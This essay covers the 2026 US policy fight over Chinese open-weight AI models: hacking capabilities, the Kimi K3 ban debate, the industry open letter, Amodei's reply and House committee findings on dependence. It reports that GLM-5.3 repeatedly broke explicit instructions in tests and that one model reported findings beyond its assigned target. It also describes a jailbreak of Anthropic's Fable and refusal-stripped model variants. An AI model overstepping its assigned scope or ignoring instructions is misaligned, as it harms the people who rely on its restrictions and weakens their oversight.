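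Cutting off funding looks less promising. Z.ai earns nothing directly when someone runs its free weights on another company's servers. The House Homeland Security Committee itself says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing sustain the leading Chinese developers through heavy losses. Losing American customers would hurt these developers, but Beijing could cover the lost revenue.

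Restrictions on distribution could do more if they were narrow. Versions of open models modified to remove refusals are common on Hugging Face, and taking down the ones with strong hacking skills would inconvenience casual criminals while leaving the original models available to everyone else.

Delaying a model's release by even a few months can matter. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. By CAISI's estimate of how far Chinese models lag American ones, delaying the next comparable Chinese model by four months would double the time available for such work. But a ban on American use does not delay a release, because the Chinese developers and Beijing make that decision.

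In November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking ability of their newest models before release, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. China's commerce ministry had proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

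Leaving a skill out of a model may be a longer-lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse. OpenAI's attempt to teach gpt-oss to hack barely worked, though a well-funded attacker might do better.

### Defenders need capable models too

The ability to find security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its July break-in because an American closed model had refused to help. Graphistry, a security software company, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend to customers who want something close to the best closed models for security work. Ryan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks the low cost of open models gives security teams a strong incentive to use them.

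A ban would mainly affect these users, because companies with security teams obey the law. American firms could switch to closed models, which are stronger. But OpenAI and Anthropic offer the strongest ones only to organisations they have approved, and the ordinary versions sometimes mistake defensive work for an attack.

Defenders get less from these models than attackers do, partly because they need a tool that stays within the systems they have permission to test. In A Security's trial, V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned target on at least 4.5% of its leads, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. That would be a problem for a bank but would hardly matter to an attacker. GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit instruction in Irregular's tests, and the firm advised companies to check how reliably it follows restrictions before giving it more access. Finding flaws is also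 only part of a defender's work, because a bank has to repair every weakness in its outlying systems, while an attacker needs only one that the bank missed.

After the breaches, South Korea's financial regulators began to consider relaxing the rules that keep banks' internal networks separate from the internet, so that banks could use AI for defence. An open-weight model running inside the bank might not require that change, because it can work without sending data outside the bank.

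## July 2026: Kimi K3 and the fight over a ban

In July 2026, the Trump administration considered making it much harder for American companies to use Chinese open-weight models, then backed off after most of the industry objected. That is partly why American companies can still run models like GLM-5.3. Weeks before considering the restrictions, the administration had forced an American company to take two of its own models offline.

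### The June controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. The jailbreak it knew of amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In a demonstration, this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Officials had presented their evidence only verbally, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's description.

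Anthropic complied, but argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). By then, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had let Mythos return on a limited basis.

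The episode showed customers that they can lose access to a closed model overnight. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the episode to give a big boost to open models, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to Marchandon, in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. The order seems to have reinforced this practice.

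On 14 July a senior US official did not rule out further action on Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). The official said there was "plenty of ongoing work" beyond a June executive order that set up a voluntary review of AI models.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July (some accounts give the day before or after). In blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also outranked Claude Opus 4.8 on a broader ranking of text answers, at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that two independent indexes placed it second and third among all models. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed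 the strongest closed models, and government testers soon found it much worse than those models at hacking.

Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so K3 was available only as a hosted service when the argument began. Three days after the launch, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run short of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

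In *Import AI 465* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered what would happen if Moonshot went ahead with the release. He expected a boom in entrepreneurship and more independence for anyone able to run the model. He also expected "unknown unknowns", because powerful AI that nobody could control would spread widely. He did not distinguish between Chinese and American weights in making this point.

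### Dean Ball's post

On 17 July Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI policy who had joined OpenAI that month as head of strategic futures, wrote on X that K3 was a very good model, about as good at coding as the best public models from early 2026. He did not think distillation could explain its performance, and he was surprised that Beijing let companies publish models this capable. But he said he "might be fine" with open release at K3's level of marginal risk (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*).

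Ball's main objection was economic. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development by discouraging investment in chips and data centres. Leading developers raise billions of dollars to build each new model and need paying customers to justify that investment. If most people use models they don't pay for, Ball argued, nobody will finance the next generation. He wrote that one probable outcome was "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as a public good, and called this a "dystopian hellscape".

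*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, replied that Ball misunderstood how markets create value. One weakness in Ball's argument is that companies running free weights for customers can still charge for the computing power. Moonshot had promised to give away K3's weights and still had more would-be subscribers than it could serve, but its sales might have fallen once other companies could host the model.

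Ball has a stronger point about the cost of training, because a developer that publishes its weights earns nothing when other companies run them. But this would lead to state-run AI in America only if private investors stopped funding AI, and Nvidia and Reflection AI have commercial reasons to keep building open models. Ball's argument is also not specific to China, because it would apply to American open models if they were good enough to take customers from OpenAI.

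He thought Chinese companies published weights because they were behind and few people would pay for second-best models from China. A director at Z.ai had made a similar point to ChinaTalk in November 2025, saying, according to Uren, that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models".

The most controversial part of the post was Ball's forecast that the administration would discourage the use of Chinese models. He thought it could do so without a ban, by warning that the models might contain backdoors. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote. He thought officials would probably not want to scare the largest cloud companies into dropping Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quoted him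 as seeing a "happy middle ground".

Many readers understandably took this as a recommendation, since Ball was explaining how to make the policy work. He later said he was not advocating that the government discourage Chinese AI, and both he and OpenAI said the post did not represent the company's position, according to Mint. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Ball as personally supportive of open models.

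Whatever Ball intended, officials could use the method he described without finding a backdoor. They could accurately warn that Chinese models "may" contain backdoors, but the same warning would be equally true of American models.

### The options in Washington

On 20 July Axios reported that support for restrictions was growing again inside the administration, which had blocked four such plans in 2025. K3 had strengthened the case for them, and some opponents, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left. An outright ban might not be necessary. One source said that "what's actually happening is slower and more durable", citing procurement rules, the threat of Entity List designations and public pressure on companies using Chinese models. Another source described a campaign to publicise possible backdoors while encouraging American open models.

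This closely matched Ball's forecast of three days earlier. Ball had worked in the White House and may have known how officials there thought, so the similarity does not show that OpenAI was shaping the policy.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. But the government did not yet have detailed safety standards for American models, as Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

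On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Bessent wrote the same day that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Both men tried to distinguish copying from openness. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), and Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP".

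Treating distillation as theft gave the administration a way to act against Moonshot without showing that K3 was dangerous to run. Supporters of open models feared that it would also lead to de facto restrictions on open models in general, including ones whose developers had not distilled anything.

### The start-ups' letter

The same day, a new group called the Little Tech Association sent letters to President Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios on behalf of nearly 200 start-ups and other companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. The signatories asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, and warned that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

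The companies had an interest in keeping access to cheap models, and their estimate of hundreds of failures was a prediction. A start-up that had fine-tuned a Chinese model would have to redo that work on another one. It could probably switch to an American open model if it could accept lower quality. American closed models would be a stronger replacement but would usually cost more. The ban would therefore raise costs for most of these companies, but it is hard to say how many would fail as a result.

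Their case gained support that week, when it emerged that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to investigate an attack on it by OpenAI models during a test. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also said that American companies should not be afraid to use "excellent" Chinese models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

### The open letter of 24 July

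On Friday 24 July Huang published his first post on X, writing that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Nine minutes later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted in support of open source. Both had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers.

The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet and many government systems. They argued that start-ups and universities could build on advanced models without training their own, and save the most expensive models for problems that need them. They also argued that competition would lower the prices of models, cloud services and chips, and that customers could keep control of their data and would not depend on one supplier. The letter does not mention the June controls on Fable, which had just shown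 that customers could lose access to a single supplier's product.

The companies admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they release it, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that prohibition was the wrong response because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They added that closed models can also fail or be stolen in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if a few closed models dominate, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories also said that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

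They offered no evidence for this last claim beyond the comparison with software. The letter does not answer the objection Seger and colleagues made in 2023, that flaws in a model are much harder to fix than flaws in code. It discusses misuse only in terms of cybersecurity and never mentions biological weapons, the main worry in the earlier dispute over open weights.

The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, a standard technique, with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. They thought "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with those attempts. They also asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models".

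The letter does not mention China, but its general case for open weights covers Chinese models, and people in Washington knew which models had prompted it. The companies never said, however, that Americans should be free to use K3 or that the government should leave Moonshot alone. A signatory could still want Washington to keep Chinese models out of the United States, on the grounds that American open models would provide the same benefits.

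This helps explain how so many rivals could sign. The letter started with 25 companies, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days later, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) lists 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI did not sign until the weekend of 25 and 26 July. The final list also includes Amazon, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, as well as CrowdStrike, which had found that R1 wrote less secure code for Tibet, and Reflection AI, which sells to customers who won't use Chinese models.

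Most of the largest signatories would profit from open models, including Microsoft, which rents out servers to run them. Fortune (2026) doubted the appeals to democracy and American leadership, and noted that everyone weighing in on the ban had a business interest in preventing it. This interest is a reason to check the companies' claims, but their arguments about cost and control are easy to confirm from how customers use the models.

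### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement on the company's website on 27 July. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He rejected the accusation that Anthropic was seeking a ban to protect its business.

Amodei was most worried that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether those governments published the weights or whether American businesses used the models. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

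His other worry was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems, meaning they would not reliably do what their developers intended. He thought open weights might increase these risks regardless of the country they came from, for much the same reasons that Seger and colleagues had given in 2023. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

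Amodei proposed three measures instead. First, he wanted the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Second, he wanted it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he said allowed Chinese developers to come within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips. Finally, he called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Start-ups and academics with less capable models would be exempt.

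Apart from the distillation measure, this is largely what Anthropic had requested in March 2025. Amodei also still thought, as he had then, that it mattered little whether Chinese developers published their weights.

| Question | Signatories of the open letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open weights? | No | No |
| Do they widen access and give customers control? | Yes | Yes |
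| Do they help defenders more than attackers? | Broadly yes | At least as likely to help attackers more |
| What should happen about distillation? | Targeted action against unlawful extraction | Policies to deter industrial-scale operations |
| Should capable models face mandatory tests before release? | Not addressed | Yes, open and closed |

Amodei based his disagreement about defenders on biology. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years at best. The letter's signatories were writing about cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw, so both sides could be right about their own examples. Amodei said that testing should settle such questions.

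Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests could still restrict open models more than closed ones. If a test found that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, a company with a closed model could add filters, watch for suspicious accounts and release it anyway. A company that wants to publish the weights cannot rely on those measures, so it would have to remove the dangerous knowledge or keep the model private. The greater risk from open models could justify this difference. Amodei also cited research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

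It is harder to see how mandatory tests would apply to Moonshot. American testers can examine a Chinese model once its weights are public, but they cannot make its developer wait for the results before releasing it. If Moonshot released an untested model, Washington would have to either let American companies use it or, in effect, ban it. Amodei recognised that testing would have to be global to work and would need Beijing's agreement. He thought China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks, but he did not say what the United States should do without such an agreement.

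### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in private

That weekend the New York Times reported that both companies had lobbied for restrictions. The Indian Express also ran the story, under the title *Silicon Valley splits over closing the borders to Chinese AI*. The table compares this and other anonymous accounts of lobbying with the companies' public statements.

| Reported claim | Basis | What the companies said |
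|---|---|---|
| Leading labs or their allies pitched a ban on open models every three to five months | One source close to the administration, speaking to Axios | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he had not discussed banning Chinese open models with the administration |
| OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied regulators, raising concerns about Chinese open models | Five people close to the discussions, speaking to the New York Times | OpenAI said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" |
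| Executives of both companies, and their investors, sought more restrictions on Chinese open models | Three people familiar with the discussions, speaking to the New York Times | Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances showed the need for a national framework for quickly evaluating new models and getting powerful AI to cyber defenders. The company also supported open source within that framework as a way of "democratizing access", but did not explain how this would work. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage" that helped foreign militaries and intelligence agencies.

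None of these replies directly contradicts the New York Times report of lobbying. Brockman spoke only about his own conversations. Amodei denied seeking a ban on open weights, but he supported mandatory testing and measures against distillers, both of which could count as "more restrictions". In June, OpenAI had also called for mandatory security evaluations, which the newspaper said could curtail open-source development.

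The published accounts don't settle the matter because they don't name the people who described the meetings, quote a proposal or say which company asked for what. "Restrictions" could mean a safety test, a ban on government use or sanctions that would drive K3 off American servers. The sources may also have had their own motives, because the story helped both officials who opposed restrictions and companies that relied on open models. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, although the two companies were on opposite sides in the story.

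The evidence that the companies warned officials about Chinese open models is strong, since several people described the warnings and both companies were giving similar ones in public. The evidence that either company asked for a ban is much weaker. It comes mainly from one anonymous source, who referred to "leading AI labs or their allies" without naming any. OpenAI's signature on the open letter is weak evidence either way, because the company signed only after the dispute became public and the letter did not mention Chinese models.

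OpenAI and Anthropic also differed on safety regulation. On 21 July OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill on frontier models. Weeks earlier, according to Axios, Anthropic had backed a stricter version that would have required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply.

### The White House backs off

The administration had debated stronger measures than its public statements suggested. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, spent weeks discussing options with Bessent and Lutnick, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. That ban might not have covered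 a cloud company that only downloaded the weights.

After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it completed a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework is voluntary, covers closed models and explicitly says that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

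The industry's objections were probably not the only reason. On 27 July Beijing warned that it would retaliate against penalties on Chinese AI companies, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland). Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington in September, and industry officials did not expect tough measures before then. Trump avoided confronting Xi over AI at their first two meetings that year because he did not want to upset relations with China or endanger the technology boom, according to *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The published accounts do not show how much each consideration mattered.

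The retreat applied to private companies. The same day the open letter appeared, the Department of Homeland Security signed its order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Axios reported in August that policy on Chinese models was "far from resolved" and that officials were still negotiating over access and procurement.

Uren predicted on 24 July that the administration would almost certainly put more Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. He also expected Beijing to become uncomfortable with its companies giving away models that could help hackers. Washington backed off within two weeks, but in October Beijing did propose limits on exporting such tools.

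## Autumn 2026: The argument from dependence

When the administration backed off in August 2026, two House committees were already asking American companies why they used Chinese models. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on competition with China, had opened a joint investigation in April. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced their report on 20 November. The report repeats the complaints about distillation and hacking, but its most important argument is commercial. It says American companies will build Chinese models into their products because the models are cheap and good enough, and that they will be hard to remove by the time Washington objects.

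"The United States has seen this movie before," the chairmen wrote in the foreword, as published by the House Homeland Security Committee. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese telecoms suppliers Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI spread similarly among police departments, farmers and power grid operators, and the federal government did not move to restrict new foreign-made drone models until December 2025.

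The committees think AI models will be harder to remove than radios, which a crew can find on a mast and take down. A developer can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without saying where it came from.

### How a free model could create dependence

The committees say the process starts when Chinese developers undercut American ones on price, which they can afford to do because state support lets them survive heavy losses. The low prices attract users, whose work on the models attracts more users. *Two Loops* (2026), from USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, describes this as a feedback loop.

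As Chinese open-weight models spread, it gets harder to tell which products are built on them. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 and only later disclosed that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The same month, the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then Japan's largest model, with some government funding. People who looked at its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. They could check because the files were available, but a customer who reaches a model only through a chatbot has no such files to inspect.

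Once enough companies rely on the models, the supplier can change the terms. The committees point out that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. They call this the start of a "monetization phase". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, also compares the strategy with Huawei's, but argues that Chinese companies profit by giving the weights away and selling the products around them.

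There is good evidence that Beijing supports all this. China's cabinet, the State Council, wants the country's open-source AI to have "international influence". Researchers at a state academy wrote fairly frankly about lock-in, describing how to pair cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation for cooperation on AI. Homeland Security News Wire expects the organisation to spread Chinese models abroad, and adds that an institution able to distribute a resource can also restrict its supply.

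It is less clear that Chinese developers publish their weights to create dependence, as the committees say they do. The writings of researchers at a state academy are not necessarily policy. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judged that government support had played a substantial role in the models' success but was not the only cause, and might not continue. A director at Z.ai had told ChinaTalk that the company needed to be open for people to use its models at all, which is a normal reason for a company with a weak brand to publish its weights. Still, the committees' argument does not require intent, because customers can come to depend on a supplier that never planned it.

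### What three companies told the committees

During the seven-month investigation, the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, Anysphere and the food delivery company DoorDash. They also received classified briefings, held closed meetings with federal agencies, researchers and industry representatives, and consulted the companies that build frontier models, which compete with the Chinese developers. Part of the report is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check all of it, though the three case studies are easier to judge.

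| Company | Chinese models it uses | What for | What it says about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen | Customer service agent | Runs a few Chinese models, only through US-based providers, and relies overwhelmingly on American ones |
| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Base for its Composer 2 coding model | Plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk |
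| DoorDash | Several families, including Kimi | Some tasks in an internal system | Treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted |

Airbnb's account comes from its statement in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The information about Anysphere's plan comes from the committees' report, as described in Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

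All three companies told the committees that they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb said that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility". DoorDash verifies that model files have not been altered and accepts only secure file formats. These are sensible precautions against tampered files, but they would not catch a backdoor that the original developer trained into the weights.

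According to Yeni Şafak, the committees did not establish that using Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information at any of the three companies. These are the best-documented cases, but they are not a representative sample, because the companies had already attracted attention for using Chinese models.

### Adoption and price

Most figures on American adoption come from OpenRouter. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites the committees' figure that about 60 per cent of the tokens requested from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, found that worldwide, Chinese models of all kinds handled close to 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, nearly triple their share in January. In October the three most-used models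 on the service were all Chinese.

The committees warned that these data could "drastically understate" use of Chinese models because they omit companies that run the weights themselves. The data also omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and counting those would lower the Chinese share. Nobody has published a figure that corrects for both.

Measuring use by tokens rather than spending also makes cheap models look more important. Rogin and Frankel write that developers favour Chinese models for large batches of routine work, which uses a lot of tokens. If 60 per cent of tokens went to models that cost a thirtieth as much per token as the rest, those models would earn about 5 per cent of the revenue. A company could send most of its tokens to Qwen and still rely on Claude for its most important work.

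Two other measures do not rely on OpenRouter. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models to power their products, though not necessarily Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital cites *The ATOM Report*'s finding that the share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models built on Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. This shows that developers prefer Qwen as a starting point, but many fine-tuned models on Hugging Face are experiments that never reach a customer.

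The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access through a hosted service. For example, if a company's support agent handled a million conversations a month at 5,000 tokens each, the monthly bill would be $75,000 at $15 per million tokens, and $2,500 at a thirtieth of that price. A big travel company could absorb the difference much more easily than a coding company whose product consists almost entirely of model calls.

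But thirty is the top of the range. CAISI's cost comparisons with DeepSeek had also shown that a model with a lower price per token can still cost more for a given task. Uren notes that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run the weights on its own machines, the arrangement with the strongest case for keeping data private.

### The 12 recommendations

Most of the committees' 12 recommendations concern government, critical infrastructure or the supply of models. The committees warned against ordinary companies using Chinese models but did not propose to stop them.

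| Aim | Measures |
|---|---|
| Remove Chinese models from sensitive places | Ban them in federal systems and federal contract work, take them out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them |
| Find out what is running | Set a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models and components inside a product |
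| Share warnings | Give companies a dedicated channel for intelligence on AI threats, have CISA coordinate reports of AI incidents, and create an independent board to investigate serious ones |
| Punish extraction | Act more firmly against unauthorised distillation, and examine American companies' sales of training data to Chinese developers |
| Build an American alternative | Offer public computing power, shared testing and lawful access to American frontier models for training, and use federal purchasing to create demand |

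The committees also want common standards with allies and better federal testing of foreign models. The bill of materials may be the most useful measure for private companies, because it addresses the strongest part of the argument, that buyers often do not know what they are using. It would also help with American models, since every company with a product built on Llama or gpt-oss needs to know if someone finds a serious flaw in the model.

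The proposal on training data is awkward for American firms. The committees found that American data-labelling companies sell Chinese developers some of the data used to train Chinese models, so those models improve partly through lawful trade with American companies as well as through distillation.

### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The comparison has the same weakness as when OpenAI made it in March 2025, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam also notes. Moonshot cannot switch off Composer 2 or change how it works, and Anysphere would still have the same model if relations with Beijing collapsed.

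If Beijing stopped new releases, a company that relied on a Chinese open-weight model would not get the next version. A model that nobody updates falls behind its rivals, and in 2026 this happened within months. But the company could see the problem coming and keep serving its customers while it looked for a replacement. Beijing's leverage would therefore build slowly, and it would be strongest over companies whose customers insist on the latest capabilities.

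Replacing a model is also cheaper than replacing a phone network. An engineer can often switch a product to a different model with a small software change. The rest of the work is rewriting prompts, repeating safety and quality tests, and redoing any fine-tuning. The committees say this can take months, which is plausible for a heavily customised product. Anysphere would still own the examples and methods it used to train Composer 2, and could apply them to another base model. It also has an unusual advantage because its owner, SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, develops the Grok models.

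Developers abandoned Llama for Qwen quickly, which suggests that they could leave Qwen just as quickly. In early 2024, hardly any of them started from a Chinese model, and within two years most did. But they moved to models that were better or cheaper, whereas a company that leaves Chinese models today would often have to accept weaker ones or pay more. The main obstacle to switching is the lack of a good alternative.

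CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese models are displacing America's open-source developers, and that if those developers gave up, switching away from Chinese models would cost more for everyone who could not afford closed ones. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition. So far American developers have kept competing. Nvidia, Reflection AI and others released open models during 2026, though most were far behind the Chinese ones.

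A change of licence is a limited threat because it applies only to new models. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT License, which has no clause allowing the company to start charging for the model later. A Chinese company could refuse to license a future model to a large American firm, but if the firm downloaded the weights anyway, the company would have to enforce the refusal in court.

Beijing could go further and stop publication altogether. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, predicts that the Chinese state will begin to restrict releases around late 2028, once foreign users are locked in or open models no longer give Chinese companies an advantage. It expects delayed international releases or limits on access to the strongest models. Observers have predicted such a turn since January 2025, but Webster's *Will China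 Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that the open releases continued.

Alibaba has since withheld the weights of the newest flagship model in its Qwen family, which Airbnb uses. If Airbnb wanted the new model, it would presumably have to use a service under Alibaba's control, and would lose the protection it gets from running the weights through American providers. Dependence on a downloaded model could therefore lead to the data risk that downloading was supposed to avoid. But Airbnb could choose instead to stay on an older Qwen, switch to another company's open model, or pay for a closed one.

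The committees' two examples are also weak evidence that Beijing would use dependence as a weapon. According to the foreword, the $5 billion was the cost of carrying out Washington's own decision to remove the equipment. That cost is a reason to decide early about places where the government already expects to want Chinese models out, such as military systems and power-grid controls. It is a poor reason to restrict everyone else, because a general ban would immediately cut off American companies' supply, which the committees fear Beijing might do later.

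### Uren's reply

Tom Uren, who writes about cybersecurity for Lawfare, largely agreed with the committees' conclusion but called their report "a bit handwavy" on the specific security dangers to companies. The committees say the risks are growing but that ordinary evaluations may not detect them. Uren replied that this is probably true of any AI system. He thought companies should take this into account wherever a model comes from, and that the three companies in the report seemed to be doing so.

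This is a fair criticism of the case against private companies' use. If tests cannot find a danger, warning companies about it does not help them tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Better evidence existed, including CAISI's results on how easily attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek. The committees' concrete examples were GLM-5.3's hacking ability and the South Korean bank breaches. Both concern attackers, who would not be affected if Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

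Uren thought the bigger danger was that American companies would fail to compete, and that the best recommendation was to build a domestic alternative. The committees suggested letting American open-weight developers train lawfully on the outputs of American frontier models, which would remove an advantage that American companies' terms of use now give Chinese models. Uren joked that the idea would horrify lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have spent the year asking Washington to treat distillation as theft. The committees could reply that they object to taking the outputs without permission, and that a licensing scheme would provide that permission. They would still have to persuade or compel the closed companies to help train cheaper rivals.

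The leading labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate on security, including against distillation. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes granting this protection on condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. Developers would then know when to expect the next American model, whereas releases such as gpt-oss were one-offs. Many hosts could offer the same weights, and competition among them would push the price towards the cost of computing, as it does for Chinese models now. The institute admits that a suitable model has to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, and that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow.

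The idea has support among Democrats too. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the select committee, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States had to lead on open source and that closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI would not be enough. But if federal agencies must give up Chinese models while American open ones remain far behind, many will buy closed models, and the ban will do little for open American developers.

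### Washington in early December

None of the committees' recommendations had become law, though several bills overlapped with them. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI from "foreign entities of concern", according to Zhou. It would also cover software that American companies build on such models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

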